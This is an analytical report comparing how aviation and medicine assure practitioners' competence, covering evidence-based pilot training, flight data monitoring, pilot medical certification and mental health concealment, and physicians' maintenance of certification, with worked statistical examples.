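European airlines can adopt evidence-based training (EBT) in two forms. Under mixed EBT, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) supported with guidance in 2015, an airline uses the new methods for part of its training but keeps the traditional checks. EU rules adopted in 2020 also allow baseline EBT, which replaces both the airline's proficiency check and the check that keeps a pilot's type rating valid. Baseline EBT is voluntary, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2021/002/R* (2021).

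The FAA gave American airlines an alternative much earlier, when it created the Advanced Qualification Program in 1990. Each airline analyses the work its own pilots do and bases its programme on that analysis. Pilots demonstrate individual manoeuvres, and examiners also assess the whole crew on a simulated airline flight. The international working group that developed EBT used data from airlines in the FAA's programme.

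| Programme | What pilots are graded on | Who chooses the exercises | Traditional checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Listed manoeuvres | Mostly the regulator | Kept |
| Mixed EBT | Manoeuvres in checks, competencies in the EBT part | Regulator for checks, airline for the EBT part | Kept |
| Baseline EBT | Competencies | Airline, using topics set for each generation of aircraft | Replaced |
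| Advanced Qualification Program | Manoeuvres and crew performance | Airline, with FAA approval | Replaced |

Iberia was the first airline approved for baseline EBT under the new European rules, according to *RMT.0599 Update of ORO.FC* (Arenas, 2021), a presentation by an EASA expert. Arenas advised airlines to spend one or two years learning the principles and another two or three on mixed EBT. An airline that started in mid-2021 and followed this advice would have been ready for baseline EBT between 2024 and 2026.

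Arenas cites a British analysis of fatal accidents in which poor handling was a factor in 14 per cent and poor non-technical skills, such as decision-making, in 32 per cent. A check that concentrates on handling could therefore miss many of the weaknesses that contribute to crashes. Arenas also defended the change by noting that pilots in accidents had held valid proficiency checks, but this is weak evidence against the checks, since nearly every airline pilot who flies legally has a valid one, including those who never crash.

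### Do instructors agree?

Instructors can fairly easily see whether a pilot strayed more than 100 feet from the assigned altitude, but they may more easily disagree about whether the same pilot showed good leadership. EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024) warns of instructors who grade too strictly or too leniently, or who overuse the middle grade or the extremes. It advises airlines to have instructors grade the same recorded flights or scripted videos, then compare the results with each other and with a set of correct grades.

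Simple agreement rates can be misleading when most pilots get the same grade. Suppose two instructors each give a 3 to 80 per cent of pilots and a 2 to the rest. They would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures EASA suggests, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

If the instructors agreed on 76 per cent of pilots, kappa would be 0.25, which is only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

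EASA sets no minimum score for agreement between instructors and instead expects airlines to keep improving, so an airline can run an approved programme without meeting any common European standard of reliability. Disagreements matter most at the lowest grade, because that grade decides whether a pilot needs more training before flying again. Instructors could agree well on average and still disagree about the few pilots near the pass mark.

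### Does less formal checking let weak pilots through?

The European rules aim to increase learning and limit formal checking. ICAO reasons that pilots learn better when they are not being tested. But an instructor who has spent hours helping a pilot may be reluctant to fail that pilot at the end. The evaluation also does not cover every competency or critical manoeuvre, so a weakness may not show up in a particular module.

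Supporters can reply that baseline EBT still stops pilots who remain below standard. A pilot also cannot escape a bad result by leaving the airline's programme, because the European Commission's rules bar them from using the type rating until they complete an EBT assessment or pass a traditional check. The older system was also more forgiving than it may sound. The Colgan captain repeatedly failed, retrained and passed, and American examiners can still give extra training during a check.

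EBT could make it easier to spot a pilot in long-term difficulty, because instructors grade the same competencies in each module. But this works only if the grades are reliable and someone acts on a poor trend. Whether baseline EBT is a stronger or weaker safeguard depends heavily on instructors' willingness to give failing grades.

Accident rates will not soon show whether EBT makes flying safer. Airlines had about 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights over a recent five-year period, according to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*. Suppose a group of airlines making 10 million flights a year all switched to EBT. At that rate they would expect seven fatal accidents in five years, or three or four if EBT halved the risk. But even if EBT made no difference, they would have about an 8 per cent chance of seeing three or fewer. Airlines could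 learn more quickly from common problems, such as unstable approaches, which flight data monitoring can detect on ordinary flights.

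## Can records of ordinary work replace periodic tests?

Flight data monitoring (FDM) is the routine analysis of data that airliners record on ordinary flights. A short-haul pilot may make more than 100 landings between six-monthly checks, with no examiner watching. FDM can cover most of those landings, so it may pick up habits that a simulator check misses. Hospitals have similarly tried to judge surgeons by their everyday results, with less success.

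### From the recorder to a phone call

Sensors on the aeroplane measure its speed, height, engine power, flap position and much else, usually once a second. A quick access recorder, which is separate from the crash-proof "black box", stores the readings. Some recorders hold more than 2,000 kinds of measurement, according to *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), the FAA's guidance on FOQA, the American version of FDM. Maintenance staff collect the data every 3 to 20 days, or the aeroplane transmits it wirelessly.

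Software on the ground then searches each flight for events, which are moments when a measurement crosses a limit the airline has set. An event can have several levels. In one FAA example, the software counts every bank steeper than 45 degrees, but the airline might contact the crew only about a bank of 60 degrees.

Suppose an airline wants to find unstable approaches, in which an aeroplane nears the runway too fast, too steeply or not ready to land. Its software logs one event if an aeroplane below 1,000 feet flies more than 15 knots above its reference landing speed, another if it descends faster than 1,000 feet a minute below that height, and a third if the wheels and flaps are not in position for landing by 500 feet. The FAA suggests all three kinds of event but leaves the speed margin to the airline. If an aeroplane with a reference speed of 140 knots is flying at 162 knots and descending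 at 1,250 feet a minute when it passes 800 feet, and its flaps reach the landing position only at 420 feet, the software logs all three events.

An analyst first checks that the events are real. A faulty sensor can produce a false one, and an aeroplane switching to a parallel runway can look as if it has drifted off course. A team of airline staff and pilots' representatives then decides what to do. The data may show that an aeroplane was too fast, but not whether the pilots misjudged the descent or a controller told them to keep their speed up.

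To find out, the team has to ask the gatekeeper, usually an airline captain chosen by the pilots' union. Only the gatekeeper can link a flight to its crew, and nobody may contact a pilot without the gatekeeper's agreement. In the FAA's model plan, the airline deletes the identifying details after seven days, and nobody can trace the crew after that.

The airline often doesn't need to know who was flying. If 8 per cent of approaches to one runway were unstable, compared with 2 per cent elsewhere, the airline might ask air traffic control to change the arrival route. The FAA considers combined data from many flights more useful for finding the causes of such problems than a detailed record of one flight.

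### Who has to monitor flights?

The CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes*, the British version of the European rule, requires airlines to run a flight data monitoring (FDM) programme for aeroplanes with a maximum takeoff mass above 27,000 kg. That includes the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 but not the ATR 72, a common regional turboprop. The programme must cover every aeroplane above the limit, not just a sample, according to the CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*. The EU also requires FDM for commercial offshore helicopters that must carry a flight data recorder.

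Until recently, European standards set no minimum performance for collecting or analysing flight data. New standards that do so were published in 2025 and will apply from December 2027, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025). An airline should process the data from at least 80 per cent of recorded flights within 22 days, or before the aeroplane has made ten more flights. It might therefore take three weeks to notice an unsafe approach, which is slow for "continuous" monitoring but much quicker than the average three-month wait for a six-monthly check.

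The scheme is still voluntary for American airlines, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*. The FAA designed it as a bargain in which airlines and pilots share anonymous trends and the FAA agrees not to use the data against them. In 1996 Congress let the FAA withhold safety information from the public if airlines submit it voluntarily and disclosure would discourage them from doing so. If the FAA made FOQA compulsory, it might need a new law to keep withholding the data.

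### Keeping the data out of disciplinary cases

Under § 13.401 in the eCFR, the FAA cannot use data from an approved FOQA programme to take enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must follow an approved plan for collecting the data, correcting any dangers found and reporting the corrections to the FAA. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline fails to act.

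That rule applies to the regulator but not to the pilot's employer, so airlines also make agreements with pilots' unions. In the FAA's model plan, the airline promises never to discipline a pilot because of FOQA data.

British airlines can make more exceptions to confidentiality. Under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, managers and pilots' representatives should sign a procedure that states who may see the data and when a pilot needs retraining. The retraining must not be a punishment. The procedure also states when the airline may lift confidentiality because of gross negligence or a "significant continuing safety concern", so a pilot who keeps flying poor approaches without meaning to could lose anonymity.

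The American model makes such a pilot much harder to find. Once the airline removes the names, nobody can tell whether the captain of this week's unstable approach also flew last month's. These protections encourage pilots to accept monitoring, but they also prevent the data from replacing tests of individual pilots.

### Does monitoring make flying safer?

The evidence the FAA offered in 2004 was mostly testimony. Airlines with flight data monitoring programmes agreed that these had prevented serious incidents and accidents, and British Airways and Scandinavian Airlines had more than 20 years' experience with them. These airlines knew their own operations well, but they had chosen to invest in monitoring and could not observe what would have happened without it. The FAA acknowledged that it was almost impossible to put a value on an unknown number of prevented accidents.

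Event rates should be easier to study than crashes, but an airline that has just started monitoring usually has no earlier rate to compare with. Later comparisons can mislead, because an airline can halve its event rate by loosening a limit. EASA declined to require targets for event rates, partly because they depend on how each airline defines an event and partly because small operators make too few flights to measure them reliably.

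Pilots may also learn where the limits are. If the software logs an event when an approach is 15 knots too fast, a pilot can fly every approach 14 knots too fast without triggering one. Airlines can look for this by examining the speeds on all their flights, as both the FAA and the CAA recommend. A cluster just below the limit would suggest that pilots were adjusting their speed to avoid triggering an event.

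A better test of FDM would compare airlines that adopted it at different times, using the same definitions throughout and measurements from every flight. EASA plans no evaluation of its new standards beyond its usual inspections and discussions with the industry.

### What ordinary flights leave out

Flight data describe what the aeroplane did, which is only indirect evidence about the pilots. Data from an ordinary flight would probably not have revealed the inattentive pilots in the Boeing 747 experiment, because the computer would have followed the route for them. Two pilots also share the work, and one may correct the other's mistake before it affects the aeroplane.

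Rare emergencies are a bigger gap in these records. An airline pilot can fly a whole career without an engine failure on takeoff, so even perfect records of ordinary flights would not show whether the pilot could handle that failure. The simulator is still the only practical way to test this.

### Medicine's nearest equivalents

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires them to review data on each doctor's work regularly between renewals of the doctor's privileges. This process is called ongoing professional practice evaluation. A hospital might look at infections, complications and how often patients return to the operating theatre. If the figures cause concern, it can begin a focused review, for example by having a colleague watch the doctor work.

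Unlike FOQA, this process identifies the doctor and directly informs decisions about privileges. It works best for doctors who do the same thing often and whose results are easy to count. A surgeon who repairs hernias every day produces more useful data than a psychiatrist or a doctor who rarely visits the hospital.

Outcome registries collect results from many hospitals and usually adjust them for how ill the patients were. England publishes heart surgeons' results, a degree of openness that aviation would not allow. Surgeons interviewed for *Professional autonomy and surveillance* thought few patients looked at the figures, though some believed publishing them reassured patients.

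Some hospitals also record operations with cameras and microphones. These recordings are closer to FDM, because reviewers can see a mistake even if the patient recovers well. But reviewers may disagree about whether a surgeon handled tissue too roughly, whereas FDM software can compare an aeroplane's speed with a fixed limit. The recordings also capture patients and the rest of the team, and a patient's lawyer may want to see them.

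### Bad luck or poor skill?

Most surgeons perform too few operations for their results to measure their skill reliably. In the studies covered by *The role of surgeon volume on patient outcome in total knee arthroplasty*, the threshold for a "high-volume" knee surgeon ranged from more than 5 operations a year to more than 70.

Suppose, for illustration, that a surgeon performs 50 similar operations a year. An average surgeon's patients have a 4 per cent chance of a serious complication, and a poor surgeon's have an 8 per cent chance. The chance of exactly k complications in n operations, each with a risk of p, is:

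P(k) = [n! / (k! × (n - k)!)] × p^k × (1 - p)^(n - k)

An average surgeon would expect two complications a year, and a poor surgeon would expect four. The table shows what happens if the hospital investigates every surgeon with four or more complications in a year, or 16 or more in five years.

| | One year, 50 operations | Five years, 250 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Complications expected, average surgeon | 2 | 10 |
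| Complications expected, poor surgeon | 4 | 20 |
| Hospital investigates at | 4 or more | 16 or more |
| Poor surgeons investigated | 57% | 85% |
| Average surgeons investigated | 14% | 5% |

If 50 of 1,000 surgeons were poor, the one-year rule would pick out about 29 of them, along with 132 average surgeons who had been unlucky. The five-year rule would pick out about 43 poor surgeons and 43 average ones. Over those five years, each poor surgeon's patients would have had about ten more complications than an average surgeon's. Real patients also differ in how ill they are, which makes surgeons harder to compare.

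Deaths are even less informative for safer operations. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, point out that for some procedures an analysis of individual surgeons may lack statistical power. If one patient in 1,000 normally dies, a surgeon with five times that death rate who performs 50 operations a year would still have no deaths in 78 per cent of years. (Death rates might have exposed the British family doctor Harold Shipman sooner, but he was murdering his patients.)

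Real registry data show the same problem. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes a study by Quinn and colleagues of 2,724 doctors at 51 Illinois hospitals, using 30 months of data. The median reliability of the doctors' results was 0.1, meaning that only about a tenth of the variation reflected lasting differences between doctors and the rest was chance. With m times as many cases, a reliability of r becomes:

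m × r / (1 + (m - 1) × r)

To get from 0.1 to 0.7, a common minimum for comparing doctors, the registry would need 21 times as many cases per doctor. Collecting them at the same pace would take more than 50 years.

Combining surgeons' results can help, but some hospitals also have too few cases. According to *Assessment of variation in 30‐day mortality following cancer surgeries among older adults*, a quarter of the US hospitals studied performed fewer than 10 cancer operations over three years on patients in traditional Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The British guidelines *Organisation and provision of head and neck cancer surgical services* reject reporting by individual surgeon as neither useful nor valid in that field.

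### Should the data decide who keeps working?

Supporters of continuous evidence argue that periodic tests have become redundant. A test samples a few hours of someone's best behaviour, while records can cover months of real work. Testing a pilot on normal approaches seems wasteful if the airline already has data on 100 that the pilot has flown. Records can also reveal a problem within weeks.

Opponents reply that people stop providing honest information once they can lose their licence over it. This is a strong argument against using voluntary safety reports, which a pilot can decide not to write. It is weaker against FDM, because the recorder runs whether or not the pilot approves. But the gatekeeper still relies on crews to explain what happened, and an American airline can end its programme at any time, perhaps because its pilots no longer support it.

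Punishment could also change how people work. The FAA's list of events includes go-arounds, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. This is usually the safe response to an unstable approach. If go-arounds counted against pilots, some might land from a bad approach to protect their records. Surgeons could similarly improve their figures by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

As supporters argue, records of ordinary work could reasonably replace part of a pilot's test of routine skills, but they can't replace the testing of emergencies. Most surgeons have too few cases for their records to justify taking away their authority. Airlines can still use anonymous data to decide what all their pilots should practise, as evidence-based training already does. When records identify individuals, a worrying pattern should lead to a simulator session or a colleague observing in the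 operating theatre rather than revocation, because many of the people flagged will have done nothing wrong.

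## Do pilots' medical certificates find illness or teach pilots to hide it?

A pilot with a narrowing coronary artery or untreated depression can still fly a perfect simulator session, so regulators look for illness in a separate medical examination. But much of what the examiner learns comes from the pilot, who may lose a career by answering honestly.

### What the examiner looks for

According to *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots* (Evans and Radcliffe, 2012), a pilot's medical examination is meant to assess whether the pilot is physically able to fly safely, including in an emergency, and how likely the pilot is to become incapacitated before the certificate expires. The examiner asks about past illness, symptoms and medication, then looks for physical signs of any other condition.

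American private pilots need only a third-class certificate, the lowest of three classes. It lasts five years for pilots under 40 and two years for older ones, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Flying Through the Golden Years*.

US rules list conditions that normally disqualify a pilot from every class of medical certificate, including epilepsy, psychosis, bipolar disorder, a past heart attack, and dependence on alcohol or drugs. The FAA can still let such a pilot fly through a special issuance, which has an end date and may carry requirements. For example, a pilot who has had a heart attack may have to keep submitting new heart tests. Pilots recovering from alcohol dependence can also return with a special issuance, usually through a monitoring programme called HIMS. For a stable condition, such as blindness in one eye, the FAA can instead issue a waiver that never expires.

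### How the 1% rule works

For airline flying with two pilots, Britain limits a pilot's risk of incapacitation to 1 per cent per year. A British workshop on pilots' hearts proposed this "1% rule" in 1984, according to *Refreshing the “1% Rule” as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level* (Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, 2023). ICAO has endorsed the rule, but the FAA had not adopted it by 2023. Canada's limit is 2 per cent.

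The limit comes from engineering. *Return to flying after coronary artery disease*, a report on Malaysian pilots, explains that the rule starts from a target of one fatal accident per 10 million flying hours and allows pilot incapacitation to cause a hundredth of them. That leaves one accident per billion hours. The rule reaches this figure in three steps:

1. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, so a yearly risk of 1 per cent is about one in a million per hour.
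2. About a tenth of flight time is critical, meaning that the aeroplane is below 1,500 feet.
3. If one pilot collapses during that time, the other fails to take over safely one time in a hundred.

The accident risk per hour is therefore:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, who work for the FAA, checked these assumptions against newer data.

| | Original rule | FAA update |
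|---|---|---|
| Incapacitations per million hours | 1 | 1.17 |
| Share of flight time that is critical | 10% | 3% |
| Chance that the other pilot fails to take over | 1% | 0.25% to 1% |
| Accidents per billion hours | 1 | 0.09 to 0.35 |

The critical share fell mainly because the original rule assumed one-hour flights, while the update assumes two-hour flights. On the updated figures, the 1 per cent limit is stricter than its target requires. A pilot's yearly risk could rise to about 2.8 per cent before the accident rate reached one per billion hours, even on the most cautious estimate of the other pilot's reliability.

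That estimate is the least certain number in the rule. It comes from a British airline's simulator study, published in 1984, in which the second pilot failed to take over about once in 400 incapacitations. The rule's designers raised this to one in 100 because pilots in a simulator expect trouble. In the stall experiment described earlier, far more pilots responded wrongly when the stall surprised them, which suggests that the adjustment is sensible. But that experiment tested a different task, and nobody has repeated the 1984 study with modern crews and aircraft. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas recommended that the FAA consider repeating it.

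The rule also assumes that the second pilot always copes above 1,500 feet. Because the updated figures put 97 per cent of flight time there, the accident risk would double if the second pilot failed to cope with about one in 3,200 incapacitations above that height. Proposals to leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise would make this assumption matter more. ALPA's *Aeromedical concerns with extended minimum crew operations* (2025), from the North American pilots' union, points out that in the rule's calculation the second pilot reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000.

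Another assumption is that incapacitations happen evenly throughout the day and year. But heart attacks are more common in the morning, so a flight's risk depends partly on when it leaves.

### How often do pilots become incapacitated?

Evans and Radcliffe counted every known incapacitation, on or off duty, among 16,145 British commercial pilots in 2004. They defined incapacitation as any medical event that would have left a pilot unable to fly for at least ten minutes. They found 40 cases, a yearly rate of 0.25 per cent, but the true rate is probably higher because pilots did not have to report short illnesses. Among men, the rate rose from 0.11 per cent in their 20s to 0.42 per cent in their 50s and 1.2 per cent in their 60s. That puts the average man in his 60s above the 1 per cent limit, although the figure for that age group is based on only seven cases.

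A study of US airline pilots from 1993 to 1998, cited by Evans and Radcliffe, found 0.45 in-flight incapacitations per million hours. It identified 50 in-flight medical events, including milder impairments. Two led to nonfatal accidents, one caused by an unsuitable contact lens and the other by fatigue. This record is reassuring but barely tests the 1% rule, because under that rule only about one in 1,000 incapacitations would be expected to cause an accident.

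All 40 British pilots had passed an examination and became incapacitated before the next one. Evans and Radcliffe do not estimate how many of these cases an examiner could have predicted. Half the cases involved the heart or the brain's blood vessels, where doctors can at least look for risk factors. The rest included collapsed lungs, a burst appendix and panic attacks. No screening method can reliably predict a first epileptic seizure. Even perfect screening for heart disease and stroke would have prevented only about half of the cases.

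Real screening is much less accurate. If a test picked out 20 of the 40 pilots in advance but also flagged 5 per cent of the others, the regulator would have to ground or investigate about 800 healthy pilots to stop those 20. Flight Safety Foundation reported doubts about a heart-risk calculator used by one regulator, because it relied on data more than 30 years old and researchers had found very little evidence that it worked for airline pilots.

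The British figures show how much the system depends on pilots reporting illness between examinations. British pilots must tell the regulator about any illness lasting 21 days or more, and 700 of them, or 4.3 per cent, were temporarily unfit at some point that year. The figures do not show that examinations are useless, because the study did not include pilots whom examiners had already grounded.

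### What happened when private pilots got lighter rules?

Since May 2017, a program called BasicMed has let many American private pilots fly without a current FAA medical certificate. They must have held one at some time since 2006, and they must see an ordinary doctor every four years and take an online course. They may fly only small aircraft and not for pay. Nearly 80,000 pilots had qualified by March 2023, according to pilots' association figures in General Aviation News (2023).

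*Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots* (Mills and Greenhaw, 2021) compared 28,904 BasicMed pilots with 95,305 pilots who held third-class certificates. The BasicMed group had 7.3 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 7.0 for the certified group. After adjustment for age, flying time and other differences, BasicMed pilots had 5 per cent higher odds of a fatal accident, but the plausible range ran from 28 per cent lower to 55 per cent higher. Half of the BasicMed pilots who had accidents had seen an FAA examiner within the previous 2.9 years, so the study provides little evidence about what happens after a decade without seeing one.

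Death records are less favourable to BasicMed. *Assessing Mortality Between the BasicMed Population and Third-Class Medically Certificated Pilots* (Norris, Skaggs and Chidester, 2022) found 39 deaths from stroke or heart attack among about 29,000 BasicMed pilots and five among about 28,000 pilots with third-class certificates. The BasicMed pilots were older and much more likely to have needed a special issuance (31 per cent against 9 per cent). After adjustment for both differences, their risk of dying from these causes was still three times as high, though with so few deaths the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8.

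These results are compatible because private pilots spend so little time in the air. BasicMed pilots died of stroke or heart attack at a rate of 0.59 per 1,000 a year, or about 17 deaths a year in a group this size. Mills and Greenhaw's figures imply that each pilot flew about 50 hours a year. If the deaths came at random times, only about one every ten years would happen in flight. Non-fatal strokes and heart attacks would add to that, but the difference could easily be too small to show up in accident statistics.

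It is also unclear whether BasicMed made anyone less healthy. About 30,000 inactive pilots returned to flying under it, and some may have stopped because they expected the FAA to refuse them a certificate. Norris and colleagues suggest that others may have received less care once the FAA stopped requiring it. They cite earlier research in which pilots with a special issuance had 33 per cent lower odds of dying while certified, but 35 per cent higher odds in the four years after their certificates expired. That could mean monitoring protects pilots, or that pilots let their certificates lapse when they become seriously ill.

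### Illness that pilots keep to themselves

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. An examiner had renewed his medical certificate the previous summer. In the months before the crash he saw several doctors about his mental health, and one recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. Neither he nor the doctors told the airline or the regulator.

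The 1% rule offers no protection against such a case, because it assumes that the second pilot can reach the controls.

Pilots have a strong reason to hide illness. According to *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety*, surveys by Hoffman and colleagues found that US military aviators frequently admitted avoiding health care for fear of losing their flying status, and that other American pilots may delay care for similar reasons. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, an anonymous survey of 1,220 French airline pilots, 28 per cent did not want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate. But 54 per cent said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that their careers would not suffer. Pilots with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to answer, and some who said they would report symptoms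 might not.

Concern in the United States grew in late 2023, when prosecutors charged an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot with trying to disable a jet's engines in flight. He told police he was having a nervous breakdown, according to KSL's *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers*. His case shows that a pilot in crisis can still get into a cockpit, but it does not show that more lenient medical rules would have led him to seek help.

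Pilots also hide physical illness. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* linked at least 5 per cent of fatal US accidents in general aviation (mostly private flying) in 2015 to pilots' unreported health problems. Many countries have responded to concealment by requiring doctors to notify the aviation authority about unfit pilots. Such a rule might have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, but it could also discourage other pilots from seeing a doctor.

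### The case for strict exclusion

Passengers cannot judge a pilot's health, and they suffer most of the harm if a regulator is too lenient. The Germanwings co-pilot had told the authorities about an earlier episode of depression, and they had let him return to flying after treatment. If they had permanently excluded everyone with such a history, he would not have been in the cockpit.

The argument is also strong for people who fly alone. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Medical Issues In Light Aircraft Crashes* describes two fatal crashes of home-built aircraft after their pilots became incapacitated. Both pilots had severe heart disease and expired medical certificates, but could legally fly under the rules for light sport aircraft. In Australian records, heart attacks made up a tiny share of reported incidents but half of the fatal accidents with medical causes, according to *Endogenous Risk Factors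 of Cardiovascular Diseases (CVDs) in Military Professionals*. The fatal accidents happened on flights with only one pilot.

Permanent exclusion for depression, however, would remove many pilots to prevent a very rare act. Estimates of major depression among pilots range from 1.9 to 12.6 per cent, according to *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*. In a workforce the size of Britain's in 2004, that would be about 300 to 2,000 pilots. The Germanwings co-pilot might also have hidden his first episode if he had known that reporting it would end his career.

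Whether a strict or a lenient rule is safer depends on how many more pilots would report illness under the lenient one, and how safe they are after treatment. Suppose 100 pilots have depression. Under a strict rule, 30 report it and lose their certificates, while 70 keep flying untreated. Under a lenient rule, 80 report it and 60 of them return to flying after treatment, while the 20 who don't report it keep flying untreated. The lenient rule replaces 50 untreated pilots with 60 treated ones, so it is safer if a treated pilot poses less than five-sixths of the risk of an untreated one.

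If the lenient rule persuaded only ten more pilots to report their depression, and 30 of the 40 who reported it returned to flying, a treated pilot would have to pose less than a third of the risk of an untreated one for the lenient rule to be safer. Strict exclusion therefore makes most sense for conditions that examiners can detect without the pilot's help, such as an abnormal heart rhythm on an electrocardiogram, and less for depression, which a pilot can easily hide.

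### What would the Senate's bills change?

On 24 September 2026, the US Senate unanimously passed two bills intended to make pilots more willing to seek treatment. Ryan (2026), in *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*, describes both. The John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act, named after a student pilot who died by suicide, would:

- give the FAA 18 months to update its medical rules
- require regular reviews of special issuance for mental health, including whether to accept more medications and treatments
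- make the FAA consider letting specially trained examiners issue more certificates themselves
- authorise up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028 to train examiners and reduce the backlog
- give the FAA two years to carry out an expert committee's 2024 recommendations, or explain to Congress why it rejected any of them

The Aviation Medication Transparency Act would require the FAA to publish clear guidance on which medications pilots may take, which ones disqualify them from flying or holding a certificate, and when pilots must wait before returning to duty.

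Neither Senate bill can become law without further action in the House of Representatives. The House passed its own mental health bill in September 2025, but the Senate's version differs. A House committee approved a separate medication bill in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *House Panel Advances FAA Medication Transparency Bill*). By early December, news outlets had reported no further House vote on either Senate bill.

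Pilots would lose less by being honest if guidance were clear and decisions were faster. Pilots who change the dose of an antidepressant may currently have to stop flying for three months, according to KSL. The FAA says that most mental health conditions do not disqualify a pilot who gets treatment. But the French pilots were responding to a hypothetical guarantee that their careers would not suffer, and neither bill offers one. The FAA could still ground a pilot who reports symptoms, so some pilots would still have a reason to hide them.

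## Does making doctors recertify improve patients' care?

Maintenance of certification (MOC), the programme that keeps American specialists board certified, is their closest equivalent to a pilot's recurring check. Doctors have argued about it for decades, often without separating the claim that doctors who score well on the tests give better care from the claim that making doctors take the tests improves their care. Researchers have plenty of evidence for the first claim but very little for the second.

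### How certificates got an end date

Before 1990, an internist (a specialist in adult medicine) could pass one exam and stay certified for life. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), the largest specialty board, had offered voluntary recertification since 1969. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* (Peri and Eisenberg, 2025) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of eligible doctors took up the offer.

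In December 1986 ABIM decided to put a time limit on its new certificates, joining 17 other boards. It reasoned that medical information changes quickly and that doctors' knowledge and skills decay (Fisher and Schloss, 2016, *Medical specialty certification in the United States*). From 1990, new certificates lasted ten years. Doctors who already had lifelong certificates kept them.

In 2000 the boards expanded recertification and named it Maintenance of Certification (MOC). Besides passing an exam, doctors had to show good professional conduct, keep learning, and work on improving the quality of their care (ABMS 2024). That source, a research review by the American Board of Medical Specialties, the umbrella body for 24 boards, is also the source for several of the studies below.

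In 2014 ABIM doubled the points that doctors had to earn every five years, from 50 to 100, and said it would publicly label those who fell short as "not meeting MOC requirements". Nearly 23,000 doctors signed a petition against the changes, according to Fisher and Schloss, who want the boards to abolish recertification. In 2015 ABIM apologised, saying "we got it wrong". It suspended the parts of the programme on practice assessment, patients' views and patient safety for two years, froze its fees through 2017 and let doctors earn points from ordinary continuing education.

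Most doctors were still not convinced of MOC's value after the apology. ABMS describes a 2016 national survey of more than 4,500 doctors in which only 24 per cent thought MOC activities were relevant to their patients, and 14 per cent thought they were worth the time and effort.

### From one big exam to a few questions a week

In 2022 ABIM introduced the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA) as an alternative to the exam doctors take every ten years. Doctors receive up to 30 questions a quarter, which they can answer at home using reference books. They normally have five minutes for each question, and they see the correct answer and an explanation straight away.

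The LKA runs for five years. Doctors must open at least 500 of the 600 questions and reach a passing score at the end, according to ABIM's *FAQs*. Those who fail stay certified for another year, during which they must pass the traditional exam. The first doctors to take the LKA began in 2022 and will get their results in February 2027, so nobody has yet failed it because of a low score.

In 2026, 85 per cent of doctors due for an assessment chose the new format over the traditional exam, according to ABIM. The new format costs $220 a year for a doctor's first certificate, with no separate exam fee, while the traditional exam adds a $700 test centre charge.

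Very few doctors lose certification by failing a test. ABIM reports that 99 per cent of the 94,672 certificates due for assessment in 2025 met the requirement, a figure that includes doctors who were simply keeping up with the LKA's questions. Of the 940 certificates that did not meet it, 820 belonged to doctors who never attempted the final exam. The other 120, about one in 800 of all certificates due, belonged to doctors who took the exam and failed. On its own, a failure rate this low could mean either that nearly all specialists are up to date or that the assessment is lenient.

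### Did the requirement change patients' care?

Comparing doctors who recertify with doctors who don't is a poor way to test MOC. Conscientious doctors may be more likely to complete the programme, and their patients would probably do better than other doctors' patients even without it. Many of the studies that favour the certifying boards have this problem, including those that found that doctors who take part in MOC face less discipline from state medical boards.

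The exemption for older certificates gave researchers a fairer comparison. In *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement*, Gray and colleagues (2014) compared internists who certified in 1991, just after the change, with those who certified in 1989, just before it. The 1991 group had to complete MOC by 2001, and the 1989 group did not. The two groups were at almost the same career stage, and the requirement applied based on when they had certified, not how enthusiastic they were.

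Gray and colleagues counted older Medicare patients' hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented. They then compared how much the rate rose in each group from 1999–2000 to 2002–2005.

| | Required to recertify | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 956 | 974 |
| Patients | 84,215 | 69,830 |
| Preventable hospital stays per 1,000 patients a year, before | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Preventable hospital stays per 1,000 patients a year, after | 61.8 | 61.4 |
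| Yearly cost per patient, before | $5,157 | $5,133 |
| Yearly cost per patient, after | $7,633 | $7,793 |

The rates rose in both groups as the patients aged. The raw difference in growth is:

(61.8 - 37.9) - (61.4 - 37.0) = -0.5 stays per 1,000 patients

After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.1 more stays per 1,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. MOC could therefore have reduced or increased these hospital stays by up to about 3 per cent, but a large effect is unlikely.

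Costs did differ, growing by $167 less per patient each year in the group that had to recertify, or about 2.5 per cent of the average cost. ABMS attributes this mostly to more efficient testing and treatment, and suggests that the savings could reach billions of dollars a year nationally. That is possible, since preventable hospital stays did not increase. But hospital stays are a narrow measure of quality, and some of the care that patients no longer received may have been useful.

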